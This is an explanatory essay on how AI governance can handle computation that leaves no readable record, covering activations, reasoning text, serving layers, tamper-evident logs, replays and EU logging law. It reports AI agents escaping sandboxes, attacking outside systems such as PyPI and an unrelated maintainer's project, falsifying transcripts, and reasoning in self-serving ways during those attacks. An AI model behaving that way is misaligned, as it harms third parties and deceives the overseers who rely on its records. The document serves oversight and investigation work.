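# How governance can treat AI computation that leaves no inspectable trace

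## Where an AI system computes and what gets written down

AI governance consists of the laws, standards and company practices meant to keep artificial intelligence under control, and most of it depends on records. Auditors read logs, regulators ask for documentation, and courts order companies to hand over files. AI systems make this harder because they do much of their work without producing anything that outsiders, or sometimes even the company running the system, could read afterwards.

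A *trace* is any record of a computation from which someone can later learn what happened. It is *inspectable* for an overseer if they can obtain it in a form they can read and test. The same log may be inspectable for a model's developer but not for a regulator, so whether a system is inspectable depends on who is overseeing it.

### How a language model produces text

Most current AI systems are built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and computes what is likely to come next. It works on *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words; "creditworthiness" might be split into three or four. The model turns each token into a list of several thousand numbers and passes these lists through a stack of *layers*. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens and then transforms each token's list separately. The model's *weights* are the numbers that determine how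 the layers do this. Developers set them in training, and in today's systems they normally stay the same from one request to the next. The *activations* are the numbers that the layers compute along the way, and they depend on the input.

One trip through the whole stack is a *forward pass*. It produces a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and the software then picks a token, usually with some randomness (this is called sampling). The system feeds the full sequence so far, including the new token, back in as input to compute the next token (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026, *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*). A reply of 500 tokens takes about 500 forward passes.

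The loop matters for oversight because it limits where information can travel. Within a forward pass, results move only from lower layers to higher ones, so layer 1 cannot use what layer 40 computed. In later passes, each layer can also read stored states from earlier tokens, but only those from its own level. A result from the top layers can therefore reach the bottom layers only as a written token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this a bottleneck and infer that a task with enough sequential steps will force the model to put some of its working into text. This inference is weaker for designs with recurrent depth, which run the same layers several times per token.

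Nobody routinely stores all activations, partly because there are so many. In a model with 60 layers and 5,000 numbers per token at each layer, a 1,000-token reply produces 300 million numbers, even counting only one list per layer. A person can't tell what any of these numbers means by looking at it.

Serving software does keep some activations for a while. OpenAI caches the intermediate states that let a model refer back to earlier tokens, which saves time and money by avoiding repeated work. The cache holds these states as numbers and doesn't include the tokens themselves. Under OpenAI's published data-retention terms for business customers, the cached states are gone after 24 hours. An investigator who wants activations will therefore usually need the weights and the exact input, and will have to run the forward passes again.

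### Agents and the software around them

An *agent* is a language model running in a loop with software that carries out actions for it. The model writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a function, such as a search or a payment, and gives its inputs. Ordinary software outside the model reads that text, performs the action and adds the result to the model's input. The next forward pass starts from this updated input. Current agents browse the internet, write and run code, and work with other agents, according to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body.

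Agents also have memory, which today is mostly text that the software saves and later loads back into the input. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) count text-based memory among the properties that make it possible to oversee present systems. They warn that future systems may store memories as lists of numbers, or keep changing their weights between sessions.

The *serving layer* is the provider's software between a customer's request and the reply. It handles routing, hidden instructions, steering, sampling, filtering, caching and summarising. Software also processes a prompt before it reaches a model on a home computer. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) traces a prompt through consumer programs that run models locally. These programs parse and transform the request, construct the actual prompt, split it into tokens, manage the stored states and may record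 the conversation.

Most hosted services also insert a hidden system prompt, which can contain routing strategies, limits on tool use, compliance rules or a brand's tone of voice, according to *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025). A router may choose which of several models answers. Even the model's name does not fully identify what is running, because companies that host the same open model may have compressed it, watermarked it or trained it further. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) raises this possibility, drawing on earlier work on identifying models from their outputs.

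Customers who buy access to AI models through a gateway, an intermediary that offers many companies' models through one interface, cannot see how it routes their requests, which model it picks or what settings it applies (*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, 2026). A gateway can also drop part of a long prompt without telling anyone.

The operators of these services can see much more. For each request, a gateway or cloud platform can record the time, the caller, the model that answered, the token counts and the cost. *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (2026) examined eleven such systems and found that at least six can record the time, the caller and the requested or served model without storing any of the text. An overseer may therefore be able to find out who used which model and when, but have no way to learn what the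 request was about.

### Three kinds of computation

The work of an AI system falls into three kinds according to the evidence it leaves.

*Explicit steps* are discrete actions outside the model, such as calling a tool, changing a file or sending a message. Software carries them out one at a time and can log each as it happens.

The provider's own code performs *serving-layer computation*. The provider could log it as thoroughly as a bank logs transfers, but the provider decides which records to keep and holds them itself.

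*Computation in activations* is the arithmetic a model performs in its forward passes. A log may record the model's inputs and outputs, but it does not record the steps between them. Researchers use the term latent computation when a model solves part of a problem in its activations without writing that part out.

In steering, the provider's software adjusts activations during a forward pass to push the model's behaviour in some direction. The effect occurs inside the model, but steering belongs to the serving layer because somebody configured it and software can log the configuration.

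Written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text a model produces on the way to its answer or action. It falls between explicit steps and computation in activations. Like a logged action, it can be stored and read, but the process that generates it, a series of forward passes, doesn't guarantee that it describes what produced the answer. A model can write "existing debts too high" when a postcode had more influence on the output. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which written reasoning describes what actually produced the output.

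The text is more than commentary, because a model needs its own notes to make progress on a long problem. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares these notes to the working one jots down for a hard sum, but adds that they are not a complete record of what happens inside the model. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that reading the text is a real opportunity to catch an intent to misbehave, though some misbehaviour will go unnoticed. That opportunity may also be shrinking. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes, from proxies it describes as imperfect, that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning text as they grow more intelligent.

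Access to a model's reasoning text depends heavily on who runs the model. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* makes clear that anyone who runs gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI has published, can read its raw reasoning, but customers of the company's hosted models cannot. Those customers get a count of the reasoning tokens, a bill for them and, if they ask, a summary. In one sample response in OpenAI's programming guide *Reasoning models*, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning, so the customer cannot read 86% of the output it pays for.

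Customers who have opted out of storage can receive the model's reasoning as an encrypted trace, which they keep in their own files but cannot read. They can send it back with their next request so that the model can continue where it left off.

### A declined loan

Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to decide on small loans. The bank built the agent on a hosted model from a provider that both trained the model and serves it. (Ansari (2026) stresses in *Beyond Training* that the developer who trains a model is often not the company that serves it.) An applicant asks for €8,000. The agent queries a credit bureau, which returns a score and a list of past debts, and the bank's software sends all of this to the provider.

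A router there passes the request to the cheaper of two models. The serving software adds hidden instructions before the request, including one to treat gaps in employment as a warning sign. The model writes reasoning about the applicant's debts, then a tool call that marks the application as declined. The bank's software executes the call and sends a letter that mentions existing debts.

Nobody can say for certain why the bank refused the loan, even though nobody lied or deleted anything. The reason may have been the applicant's debts, or the hidden instruction if the applicant once took a year off to care for a parent. The cheaper model may have misread the bureau's file where the more expensive one would have read it correctly. Or the activations may have carried some association with the applicant's address that never appeared in the text.

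On terms like those that OpenAI publishes, the traces would be spread roughly as follows.

| Point in the case | Trace, and who records it | Applicant sees | Bank sees | Provider sees | Regulator sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query to the credit bureau | Request, reply and time, in the bank's and the bureau's logs | Nothing by default | All of it | The reply, as model input | What the bank hands over |
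| Routing and hidden instructions | Model chosen, instructions and settings, as far as the provider logs them | Nothing | Model name and token counts | All of it | What the provider hands over |
| Written reasoning | Full text, for as long as the provider keeps it | Nothing | A summary or an encrypted copy | Full text | The bank's summary, or what the provider hands over |
| Activations | Nothing lasting; the provider may cache some states for up to a day | Nothing | Nothing | Only what it captures or recomputes | Nothing |
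| Decision | Tool call, loan file and letter, in the bank's records | The letter | All of it | The tool call, as model output | What the bank hands over |

Two things in the table depend on choices that could change. One is how long the traces last. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-detection logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, with exceptions for legal duties and for protecting against harm. Approved customers can have their content excluded from these logs. A bank with confidential files would probably want that exclusion. Even without it, the provider's copy may already be gone if an applicant complains six weeks after the letter.

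The other is what providers pass on. Ansari compared the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud business and found that all four report token use for each request. Some models selectively switch on sub-networks called experts. Every run of such a model generates information internally about which experts handled the request, but none of the four providers gives callers a record of it. Such a record would be crude, useful at most for sorting requests by type. It is missing from the bank's files because of a product decision, not a technical limit.

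### Auditing, monitoring and investigating

Overseers want traces for three purposes, which UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* distinguishes: auditing models before deployment, monitoring them during use and investigating incidents afterwards. The requirements for a record differ considerably among these purposes. The institute also lists four surfaces on which oversight can work: activations, chain of thought, external actions and communication between agents.

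An auditor can create traces by testing a system. Before the bank releases its agent, the auditor can run a thousand invented applications through it, change the postcode in each and see whether the decisions change. The results may not carry over to real use, because UK AISI reports that frontier models are increasingly able to recognise a test and adjust to it.

Monitoring needs a trace that something can read fast enough to act on. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes the now common practice of having a second language model review an agent's tool calls and outputs, its written reasoning, or both, so that an action can be blocked before it does harm. A provider can also monitor activations when the model runs on its own systems. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for the company's internal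 traffic that uses probes (small classifiers that read activations), then a reviewing model, an investigative agent and finally human responders. The bank in the example could run a reviewing model over its agent's tool calls, but it could not run the probes.

An overseer with *black-box access* to an AI system can only send it inputs and observe its outputs. *White-box access* also lets the overseer examine the model's weights and activations, and in some arrangements alter them.

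Investigators arrive after the event and depend on the records others kept. In July 2026, AI agents working through a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing the events. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), they had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning and a message board to work with. METR found that the agents had successfully made small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out that it had missed more skilful ones.

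By Henry's count, the word "activation" never appears in METR's 91 pages. The published account therefore does not rest on activations, though someone at OpenAI may have looked at them. METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers could not either. Without even black-box access to that model, the investigators could not rerun a single step and compare the result with the transcript.

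## What makes a record usable as evidence

METR's investigators at OpenAI had many records but few ways to test them. A record becomes evidence when it helps settle a disputed question about what happened, and how much it helps depends on six properties.

*Completeness* means that the record covers every event that bears on the question. The bank's file on the declined loan holds the credit bureau's reply and the letter, but it lacks the provider's hidden instruction about gaps in employment. The file is therefore complete for the question of when the bank sent the letter, but not for the question of why it refused the loan.

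*Integrity* means that nobody has altered the record undetected. Tamper-evident logs achieve this by linking entries mathematically, so that later changes can be detected. They do not protect against an entry that was false from the start.

*Attribution* ties an event to a person, company, model or agent. This is harder with agents because they act on authority delegated by others. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a typical chain: a human delegates to a planning agent, which delegates to an executing agent, which calls a tool. Existing authorisation software usually keeps only the most recent caller in this chain. The log then identifies the executing agent, so an investigator cannot tell on whose authority it acted.

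*Causal relevance* means that what the record describes influenced the result. A file can correctly list an applicant's debts even if they had no effect on the decision to refuse the application.

A record is *readable* if the overseer can work out what it means with the time and tools available. Too many records can make this impossible. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into outsiders' systems during security tests. It had used AI agents to search roughly 141,000 transcripts for such incidents. The search missed a set of relevant transcripts, and a fourth incident came to light only in August, when staff were assembling files for METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, using a first filter to select 9.2 million for Claude to review.

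*Retention* means the record still exists when somebody asks for it. The fourth incident happened in January, so a 30-day deletion schedule would have destroyed the evidence months before anyone knew to look for it.

### Logging and producing evidence

Engineers mostly keep logs to find faults, so the logs often lack what an investigator needs. Tallam argues that an audit system should produce evidence from the outset for auditors, regulators and incident responders.

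In the proposed design, a component called the reasoning plane checks an agent's intended action, before the agent carries it out, against the whole chain of delegated authority and what the agent has already done in the session. Four other planes (network, identity, endpoint and data) then enforce the decision, and a single record links the decision to what each of them did. Without that record, an investigator would have to match entries across several logs whose clocks might disagree.

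The session history matters because steps that are harmless on their own can cause harm in combination. An agent may have permission to read a confidential file and permission to send messages outside the company. If it does both, a log of separate requests would show each action but not whether the message used the file's contents. Tallam also wants the surviving parts of an incomplete record to narrow down what the agent could have done.

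Support for this design is modest so far. Tallam built the core of the policy engine and could reconstruct the evidence in every trial, but has not yet tested the full system on a live agent benchmark. The design also covers only actions, so it could prove that the bank's agent was authorized to decline a loan and did so, but not why.

### What logs, explanations, attestations and replays can prove

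A *log* is a list of events that software writes as they happen. It can prove that an event occurred and when, for example that a tool call marked an application as declined at 14:02. A missing entry proves that an event did not occur only if the log is known to be complete.

An *explanation* is a statement of reasons, such as the bank's letter, the model's written reasoning or its answer to a later question. It proves that a person or system produced the statement, but not that the statement is true. For written reasoning, the question of whether it is true is the problem of faithfulness.

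An *attestation* is a signed statement, usually rooted in hardware, of which code and model ran. It could show whether the router sent the application to the cheaper model, but not whether that model judged the application well.

The most direct test of cause is a *replay*, which runs a recorded case again, either unchanged or with one factor altered. Suppose the bank reruns the unchanged application 100 times and gets 95 refusals, then removes the employment gap and gets 10 refusals in another 100 runs. The gap clearly matters to the system. But this doesn't prove that the gap decided this applicant's case, because the original run might have been among the few that would have ended in refusal without it.

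Replays can also correct a misleading impression left by an accurate log. In one of the incidents Anthropic disclosed, an internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it recognised that its target was real. That transcript alone would have been reassuring, but when Anthropic reran the model from points in it, the model continued the attack in most of the runs.

### A perfectly signed log with a false reason in it

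The reason stated in an agent's log for an action can be false even if every line has a valid signature, nothing is missing, and the log includes the model's full reasoning.

In the most serious of Anthropic's four incidents, its model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, while writing repeatedly that it was inside a simulation. In July, Anthropic took these statements largely at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. In September, it revised that view. It now thought the model's reasoning had been biased towards treating the internet as simulated, and conceded that it should not have made strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

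The mistake was to use an authentic explanation as proof of a cause. Better signatures would not have prevented it, since nobody doubted that the transcript was genuine. Software can make the same mistake. Anthropic tested new monitors that review a model's reasoning after the event and found they would have missed the PyPI incident because they took the reasoning as evidence that nothing real was at stake.

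The signed log is still useful because it establishes what the model wrote and when in the run it wrote it. Investigators can then compare each reason the model gave with the information it had at that point.

### A complete recording that nobody can read

A record can also fail as evidence because a regulator can't interpret it. Suppose a provider saved every activation from a model's decision to refuse a loan and signed the file. The recording would have integrity, attribution and retention. It would also contain the cause of the refusal, since the activations are the computation that produced it. But a regulator could not tell from the recording whether the applicant's address affected the decision.

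According to Taylor's summary of the *Loss of Oversight* report, developers are starting to use simple probes to read activations in production, but more advanced techniques are not yet mature enough for broad safety-critical use. A probe trained to detect deception would not help with a question about addresses, so somebody would have to build and validate a new one for the case.

An investigator could still use the file to check a replay. If the recomputed activations closely match the stored ones, the provider has probably supplied the right weights and input. If someone keeps the file, researchers may also learn to read more of it later, which could make it usable as evidence.

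### No trace in the output and no trace anywhere

If the model gave weight to the applicant's address without mentioning it, the output contains no trace of that. The trace may still be recoverable, because a forward pass is arithmetic, and running the same weights on the same input reproduces the activations, apart from small rounding differences.

An investigator needs the weights and the exact input, including the hidden instructions and every tool result. They also need the settings, such as any steering or compression, and the random seeds, the numbers that determine the software's random choices during sampling.

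The seeds matter less if the log contains the full reply, including the written reasoning. The investigator can then run the whole text through the model and read the activations at each token without generating the reply again. The seeds are still needed to check that the model would have produced those tokens.

Keeping what is needed to rerun a computation takes far less storage than keeping its activations. The 300 million activation values for a 1,000-token reply would take up about 600 megabytes at two bytes each. The text of the reply takes up a few kilobytes, and one copy of the weights serves every request. Taylor recommends something close to this, asking developers to keep logs sufficient to reproduce and investigate worrying behaviour. The main obstacle is confidentiality, because the inputs are what a customer such as a bank would want its provider to delete.

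No trace of a computation remains once every copy of something needed to reproduce it is gone. For example, a provider might delete the weights of a retired model, or its software might cut part of a long prompt without recording which part. Better methods for reading activations cannot help then, because nobody can reproduce the right activations. Whether this happens depends largely on what the provider chose to store before the dispute began.

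### Why a replay seldom matches the original

Even with everything needed to repeat a run, the second run may produce different text. One reason is that computers round their results, so the order of addition matters. For example, suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 after each addition, so the total is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

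Providers save money by *batching*, or processing several customers' requests together. The chips that run language models add up long lists of numbers in groups, and the grouping can depend on how many requests are in the batch. Because the grouping affects rounding, the same loan application can produce slightly different activations at a busy hour and at a quiet one. This usually doesn't change the output. But when two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and every later token depends on that choice. Saving the seed doesn't prevent this, and neither does always picking the highest-scoring token.

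*Deterministic inference* uses arithmetic routines rewritten to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. The same request should then give identical results on the same hardware and software. Some open-source serving programs offer this as an option, but it tends to slow the system down because the software can no longer choose the fastest routine for each batch. It also has to be on when the system makes the original decision, because a provider that turns it on after a complaint can exactly repeat only the runs made since then.

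Agents raise a further difficulty because the data and tools they use change. The credit bureau updates its file, a website takes down a page, or a tool gets a new version. Investigators can feed the recorded tool results back to the model, but only until it makes a call it did not make the first time. That call has no recorded result, so someone has to invent one.

Many investigations don't need an exact copy of the original run. Investigators may learn more about whether a factor influences a system's decisions from a few dozen imperfect runs with the factor and a few dozen without it than from one perfect copy. But they can't use those imperfect runs to certify what happened in a single run.

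### UK AISI's replays of its July 2026 incident

UK AISI relied on this kind of imperfect replay when it investigated misconduct in one of its own tests. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says the first sign was unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July 2026, so the alarm came from network traffic rather than from anyone reading a model's reasoning. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected.

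In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project whose maintainer had no connection with the test. In the transcript it called the people it was targeting "personas", as though they were part of the exercise. The investigators wanted to know whether that mistake explained the attack.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the model from the point where it was about to submit the code, using a summary of the original transcript like those agent software routinely makes when a transcript grows too long. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones and added up to 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the model was on the real internet.

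Each run started from an edited summary. In some runs, the model continued its task for up to 50 turns, while a simulator without internet access generated the tools' replies. In others, the model was asked direct questions about the maintainer and the scope of the test. Each model ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. The results were averaged over random selections of clarifications, so they show what happens as evidence accumulates, not the effect of any single fact.

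With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it kept attacking, and did so in every run even with all 16 clarifications. It mostly stopped only when the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The added information made little difference to what the model did in the replays. This is strong evidence against the simplest reading of the transcript, that the model attacked because it honestly mistook the maintainer for a simulation. If that mistake had caused the attacks, correcting it should have reduced them. However, the answers and the attacks came from separate runs, and the model may still have treated the maintainer as simulated while it was working. It sometimes wrote that the maintainer was simulated, despite the clarifications. The replays therefore do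 not establish what was going on inside the model.

The researchers attribute this to "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model reached its conclusions because they would let it continue the task. They listed 15 invalid arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human developers also have. All the invalid arguments they observed favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas ordinary carelessness should have produced some errors in the other direction. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded this pattern, but they lacked the information about training needed to test this.

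Some of the results depend on how the researchers put the question. Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said a real person would be harmed. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, there was little or no gap between the models' answers and their conduct. An investigator who asked only one of these questions would have reported a different finding depending on which one it was.

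The written reasoning was also incomplete. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the rest, an overseer would have found no written account of how the model viewed that harm.

The simulated setting limits the results further. Opus 5.5 never attacked in these replays, but it wrote more often that it might be in a test of its alignment, so its clean record may partly reflect how it behaves when it suspects a test. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of their main replay results because it recognised simulations too readily. They also acknowledge that they relied heavily on reasoning and answers from the models they were investigating, with no clear way to verify either. Without the reasoning, though, they could not have analysed the incident.

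Few overseers could have done even this much. UK AISI had the models' full reasoning, rather than the summaries ordinary customers receive, and its own transcripts of the incident. Its agreement with Anthropic let a few researchers on each side work with unredacted transcripts, while a larger group could see only redacted versions.

### What Anthropic's evidence adds

Anthropic ran its own replays of the same incident. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), a news site's account of the findings, reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from early points in the transcript. The figure fell to 13% when Anthropic rewrote parts of that earlier reasoning so that they mentioned possible harm to real people. Once the attack had begun, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, or 5% when Anthropic edited the transcript to show that the developers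 were real.

These numbers help to interpret UK AISI's result because its replays resemble those from Anthropic's later starting points. They started just before the model submitted the code, when the plan was already well advanced. Anthropic's early replays suggest that written reasoning can strongly affect what a model does, even if it doesn't reliably explain why. An investigator who replays a case from a single point may conclude that a factor is irrelevant when it would have mattered earlier. Bot Mutiny adds that Anthropic, too, used a model to simulate the tools' replies and relied on automated classifiers that it could not fully check by hand.

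Anthropic drew on a wider range of evidence for the earlier incidents in its own tests. It showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the tool results that the model had received during the PyPI attack, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. This makes it hard to blame the original misreading on ambiguous evidence or a lack of ability.

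Follow-up questions were less dependable. Mythos 5 was more likely to admit possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see the answer. A model's account of its own conduct can therefore depend on who it is told will see it.

Anthropic also analysed the model's activations, and the results weakly suggested that some of its statements were inconsistent with its internal state or overstated its confidence. These results alone would not be enough to establish misconduct, but they agree with the replays and do not depend on the model's written account. Anyone can check Anthropic's reading of the PyPI transcript, which it has published, but checking the activation analysis would require access to the model's internals.

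## Explicit steps: tool calls, actions and their logs

An agent's actions are easier to check than its activations, because a log can describe the actions in terms people understand. How much people can establish from a log depends on what the software records and who could have changed the log since.

### What an agent log holds

A useful entry for a tool call shows who made the call, on whose authority, with what inputs and result, at what time, and how the company's policy applied to it. When the bank's agent declined the €8,000 loan, the bank's software might have written this:

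| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Caller | Lending agent, version 12 |
| Authority | Head of consumer lending, for loans up to €10,000 |
| Arguments | Decline application 5521 |
| Result | Status changed to "declined" |
| Time | 14:02:11 |
| Policy decision | Allowed under rule 7 (credit report on file) |

Many logs record less than the entry above. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between recording that an action took place and recording enough to reconstruct it. A log that lists a database query but leaves out its inputs and the returned data shows only that the query took place. The paper also proves that if compliance with a rule depends on a field the log lacks, nobody can determine compliance from the log, however many entries it has. Suppose the bank requires a human to approve every refusal above €5,000. The entry above has no field for approval, so an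 auditor can't tell from it whether this refusal broke the rule.

Logs should include failed attempts too. In one example, a policy check blocks an agent's email, and the agent rewrites it and gets a human to approve the second version. If the log contains only the email that was sent, an auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the policy or worked around it.

A log entry marked "success" means only that the software ran without an error. In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave a data-analysis agent 1,054 benchmark tasks. In 405 of them, it delivered a normal-looking but wrong result and reported no failure. On one task, an agent combined two top-five rankings without a rule for matching the rows and produced a tidy table of 25 rows, and a log of that run would record the merge as successful.

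### A deleted credit query

A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a piece of data. Changing a single character produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share one. In a *hash chain*, each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Real hashes are often 64 characters long. With hashes cut to four characters, the bank's log might look like this:

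| Entry | Event | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:01:07, agent queries credit bureau | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 14:01:09, bureau returns score and debts | 7c1e | a94b |
| 3 | 14:02:11, agent declines application | a94b | 03d7 |
| 4 | 14:02:15, software sends letter | 03d7 | e650 |

Suppose the applicant never consented to a credit check, and an employee deletes entry 1 to hide the check. Entry 2 still contains 7c1e, which now matches nothing. The employee can change this value to 0000 so that entry 2 looks like the start of the log. But that changes entry 2's own hash, say to 5f20, while entry 3 still contains a94b. Repairing entry 3 breaks the link to entry 4. To hide the deletion, the employee has to recompute every later entry.

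Whoever controls the whole log can use an ordinary laptop to produce, in seconds, a new chain that omits the credit query and has every link correct. They can also cut entries off the end, because what remains is a valid shorter chain.

The usual defence is an outside anchor. Every night, the bank sends the newest hash to somebody it doesn't control, such as a regulator or a public timestamping service. If the bank later rewrites the chain, its hashes will no longer match the ones it sent. The anchor protects only the entries made before it, so the bank could still rewrite this afternoon's log before sending tonight's hash.

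A digitally signed log still needs an anchor. Nian and colleagues rank logs by how well they resist tampering, from no protection through append-only and hash-chained logs to signed ones. They put signed logs at the top because a third party can verify them without relying on the system that produced them. But if the bank holds the signing key, it can sign a rewritten log as easily as the original, so the signature only protects against tampering by others.

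### Events that never reach the log

A hash chain also can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. If the agent had bought data on the applicant from a second company through an ordinary web request, and the bank's software hadn't logged it, every link in the chain would still be correct.

*Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) describes a design in which the agent only proposes actions. A gateway decides whether its contract allows them, a separate component carries them out, and a recorder adds each event to a signed hash chain. Every event has 18 fields, including the person or system on whose behalf the agent acts, the permission it used, the gateway's decision and the hash of the previous event. A program then checks the whole record, for example to confirm that each action with an outside effect had its own approval and that none followed from a refused request.

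A proof shows that an attacker can get a forbidden run past this check only by forging a signature, finding two inputs with the same hash or exploiting a failure in how the company deployed the system. The first two are close to impossible. The practical risks are deployment failures, such as an incomplete log, and cases where the proof's assumptions don't hold. The proof assumes, for example, that the recorder is honest and that nobody has stolen its key.

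Their remedy for incomplete logs is to give only one component the credentials to change anything. If the bank's agent has no password for the loan system, it can decline a loan only through the component that logs the decision. An auditor can then check who holds the passwords, which is easier than searching for events that left no entry. The arrangement fails if the agent finds other credentials, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

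A second party's records also help. The credit bureau keeps its own log of queries. An auditor who compares it with the bank's log will notice a query that appears only in the bureau's log, even if the bank has rewritten its whole chain.

Such records take little time and storage. Rhodes and Kang, who work for the company AlphaBitCore, tested a prototype on a single machine. It added about 2.7 milliseconds to a simple task, and a compressed record of eight events took up about 1.1 kilobytes. The prototype rejected the tampered records they fed into it. Rhodes and Kang have not reported results from a working business.

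### Checking and recording an action before it happens

The moment before a tool call is a good time to make a record, because software can still stop the call. Nian and colleagues tested their own program, Aegis, which intercepts each call, checks its inputs against the company's policies, and then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. Aegis also records each decision in a signed hash chain. They report that it blocked all 48 attacks and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). It typically added 8.3 milliseconds, while a model often takes seconds to respond.

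The overhead figures are more persuasive than the security figures. The researchers chose the attacks themselves, and even if the 48 attacks had been a random sample, catching all of them would be compatible with a true miss rate of about 6%. Aegis also records which agent made a call but not the full chain of people and agents who delegated the task, the same gap that Tallam found in existing authorisation software.

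Their evidence that current agents lack such controls is indirect. They cite a scan of six prominent open-source agent projects that produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it. They reason that a system with such flaws is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That is plausible, but the scan didn't measure logging, and a project with unsafe tools could still keep a reliable log.

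They also tested a way to work out which agent wrote which part of a joint text when the logs are gone. The method hides a statistical pattern in each agent's choice of words, which an auditor can detect with a key. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of tokens correctly. In a harder test that removed every agent's identifier, agent-level accuracy was only 22% to 24%, compared with at most about 4% for other methods. That level of accuracy could give an investigator a lead, but it couldn't support a finding of responsibility. The pattern must also be in the text from the start, so a company that never planned for missing logs can't use the method.

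Agents often attach a reason to a tool call. A log can accurately preserve that reason even when it is false, as Mythos 5's statements about its simulated surroundings showed. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes that the agent instead fill in a structured form with its purpose, the expected effect of the call, and the policy and evidence it relies on. The company's server checks the form against facts it holds independently. The server blocks the call if it finds a contradiction, and sends the call to a person if information is missing or uncertain. The form can never give the agent more authority than it already had.

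In the loan case, the agent might claim that it is declining application 5521 under rule 7, based on a credit report with a particular hash. Without relying on the model, the bank's server can check that the task concerned application 5521, that rule 7 is in force and that the hash matches the report on file.

In 136 scenarios that Zhu and Wang wrote, the check always gave the outcome they had specified, and it let through none of the 96 serious contradictions. This shows that the program follows its specification. Agreement was lower in an exploratory trial with hosted models, at 156 of 224 attempts. In a third test, based on an existing security benchmark, other controls had already stopped all 12 attacks from going straight through. The new check made the refusals firmer but didn't stop any additional attacks.

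### What the law requires companies to log

Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require AI systems classed as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, to be technically able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help to identify risks and to monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum contents, such as the start and end time of each use and the people who verified the results, only for remote biometric identification, so a bank has to work out for itself which events in a lending decision are relevant.

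These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, postponed them. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The new date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit assessment, is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. High-risk systems in products covered by Annex I, such as machinery, have until 2 August 2028. The same dates apply to the duties of companies that use these systems, under the EU AI Act's *Article 26*. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, also gives December 2027 for the retention duty in Article 19.

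Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers of high-risk systems to keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the companies that use a system, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Financial institutions keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial-services law already requires. Both articles apply unless data-protection law provides otherwise. The amended Act also lets the EU's AI Office order companies it supervises to retain data, according to the text on EUR-Lex.

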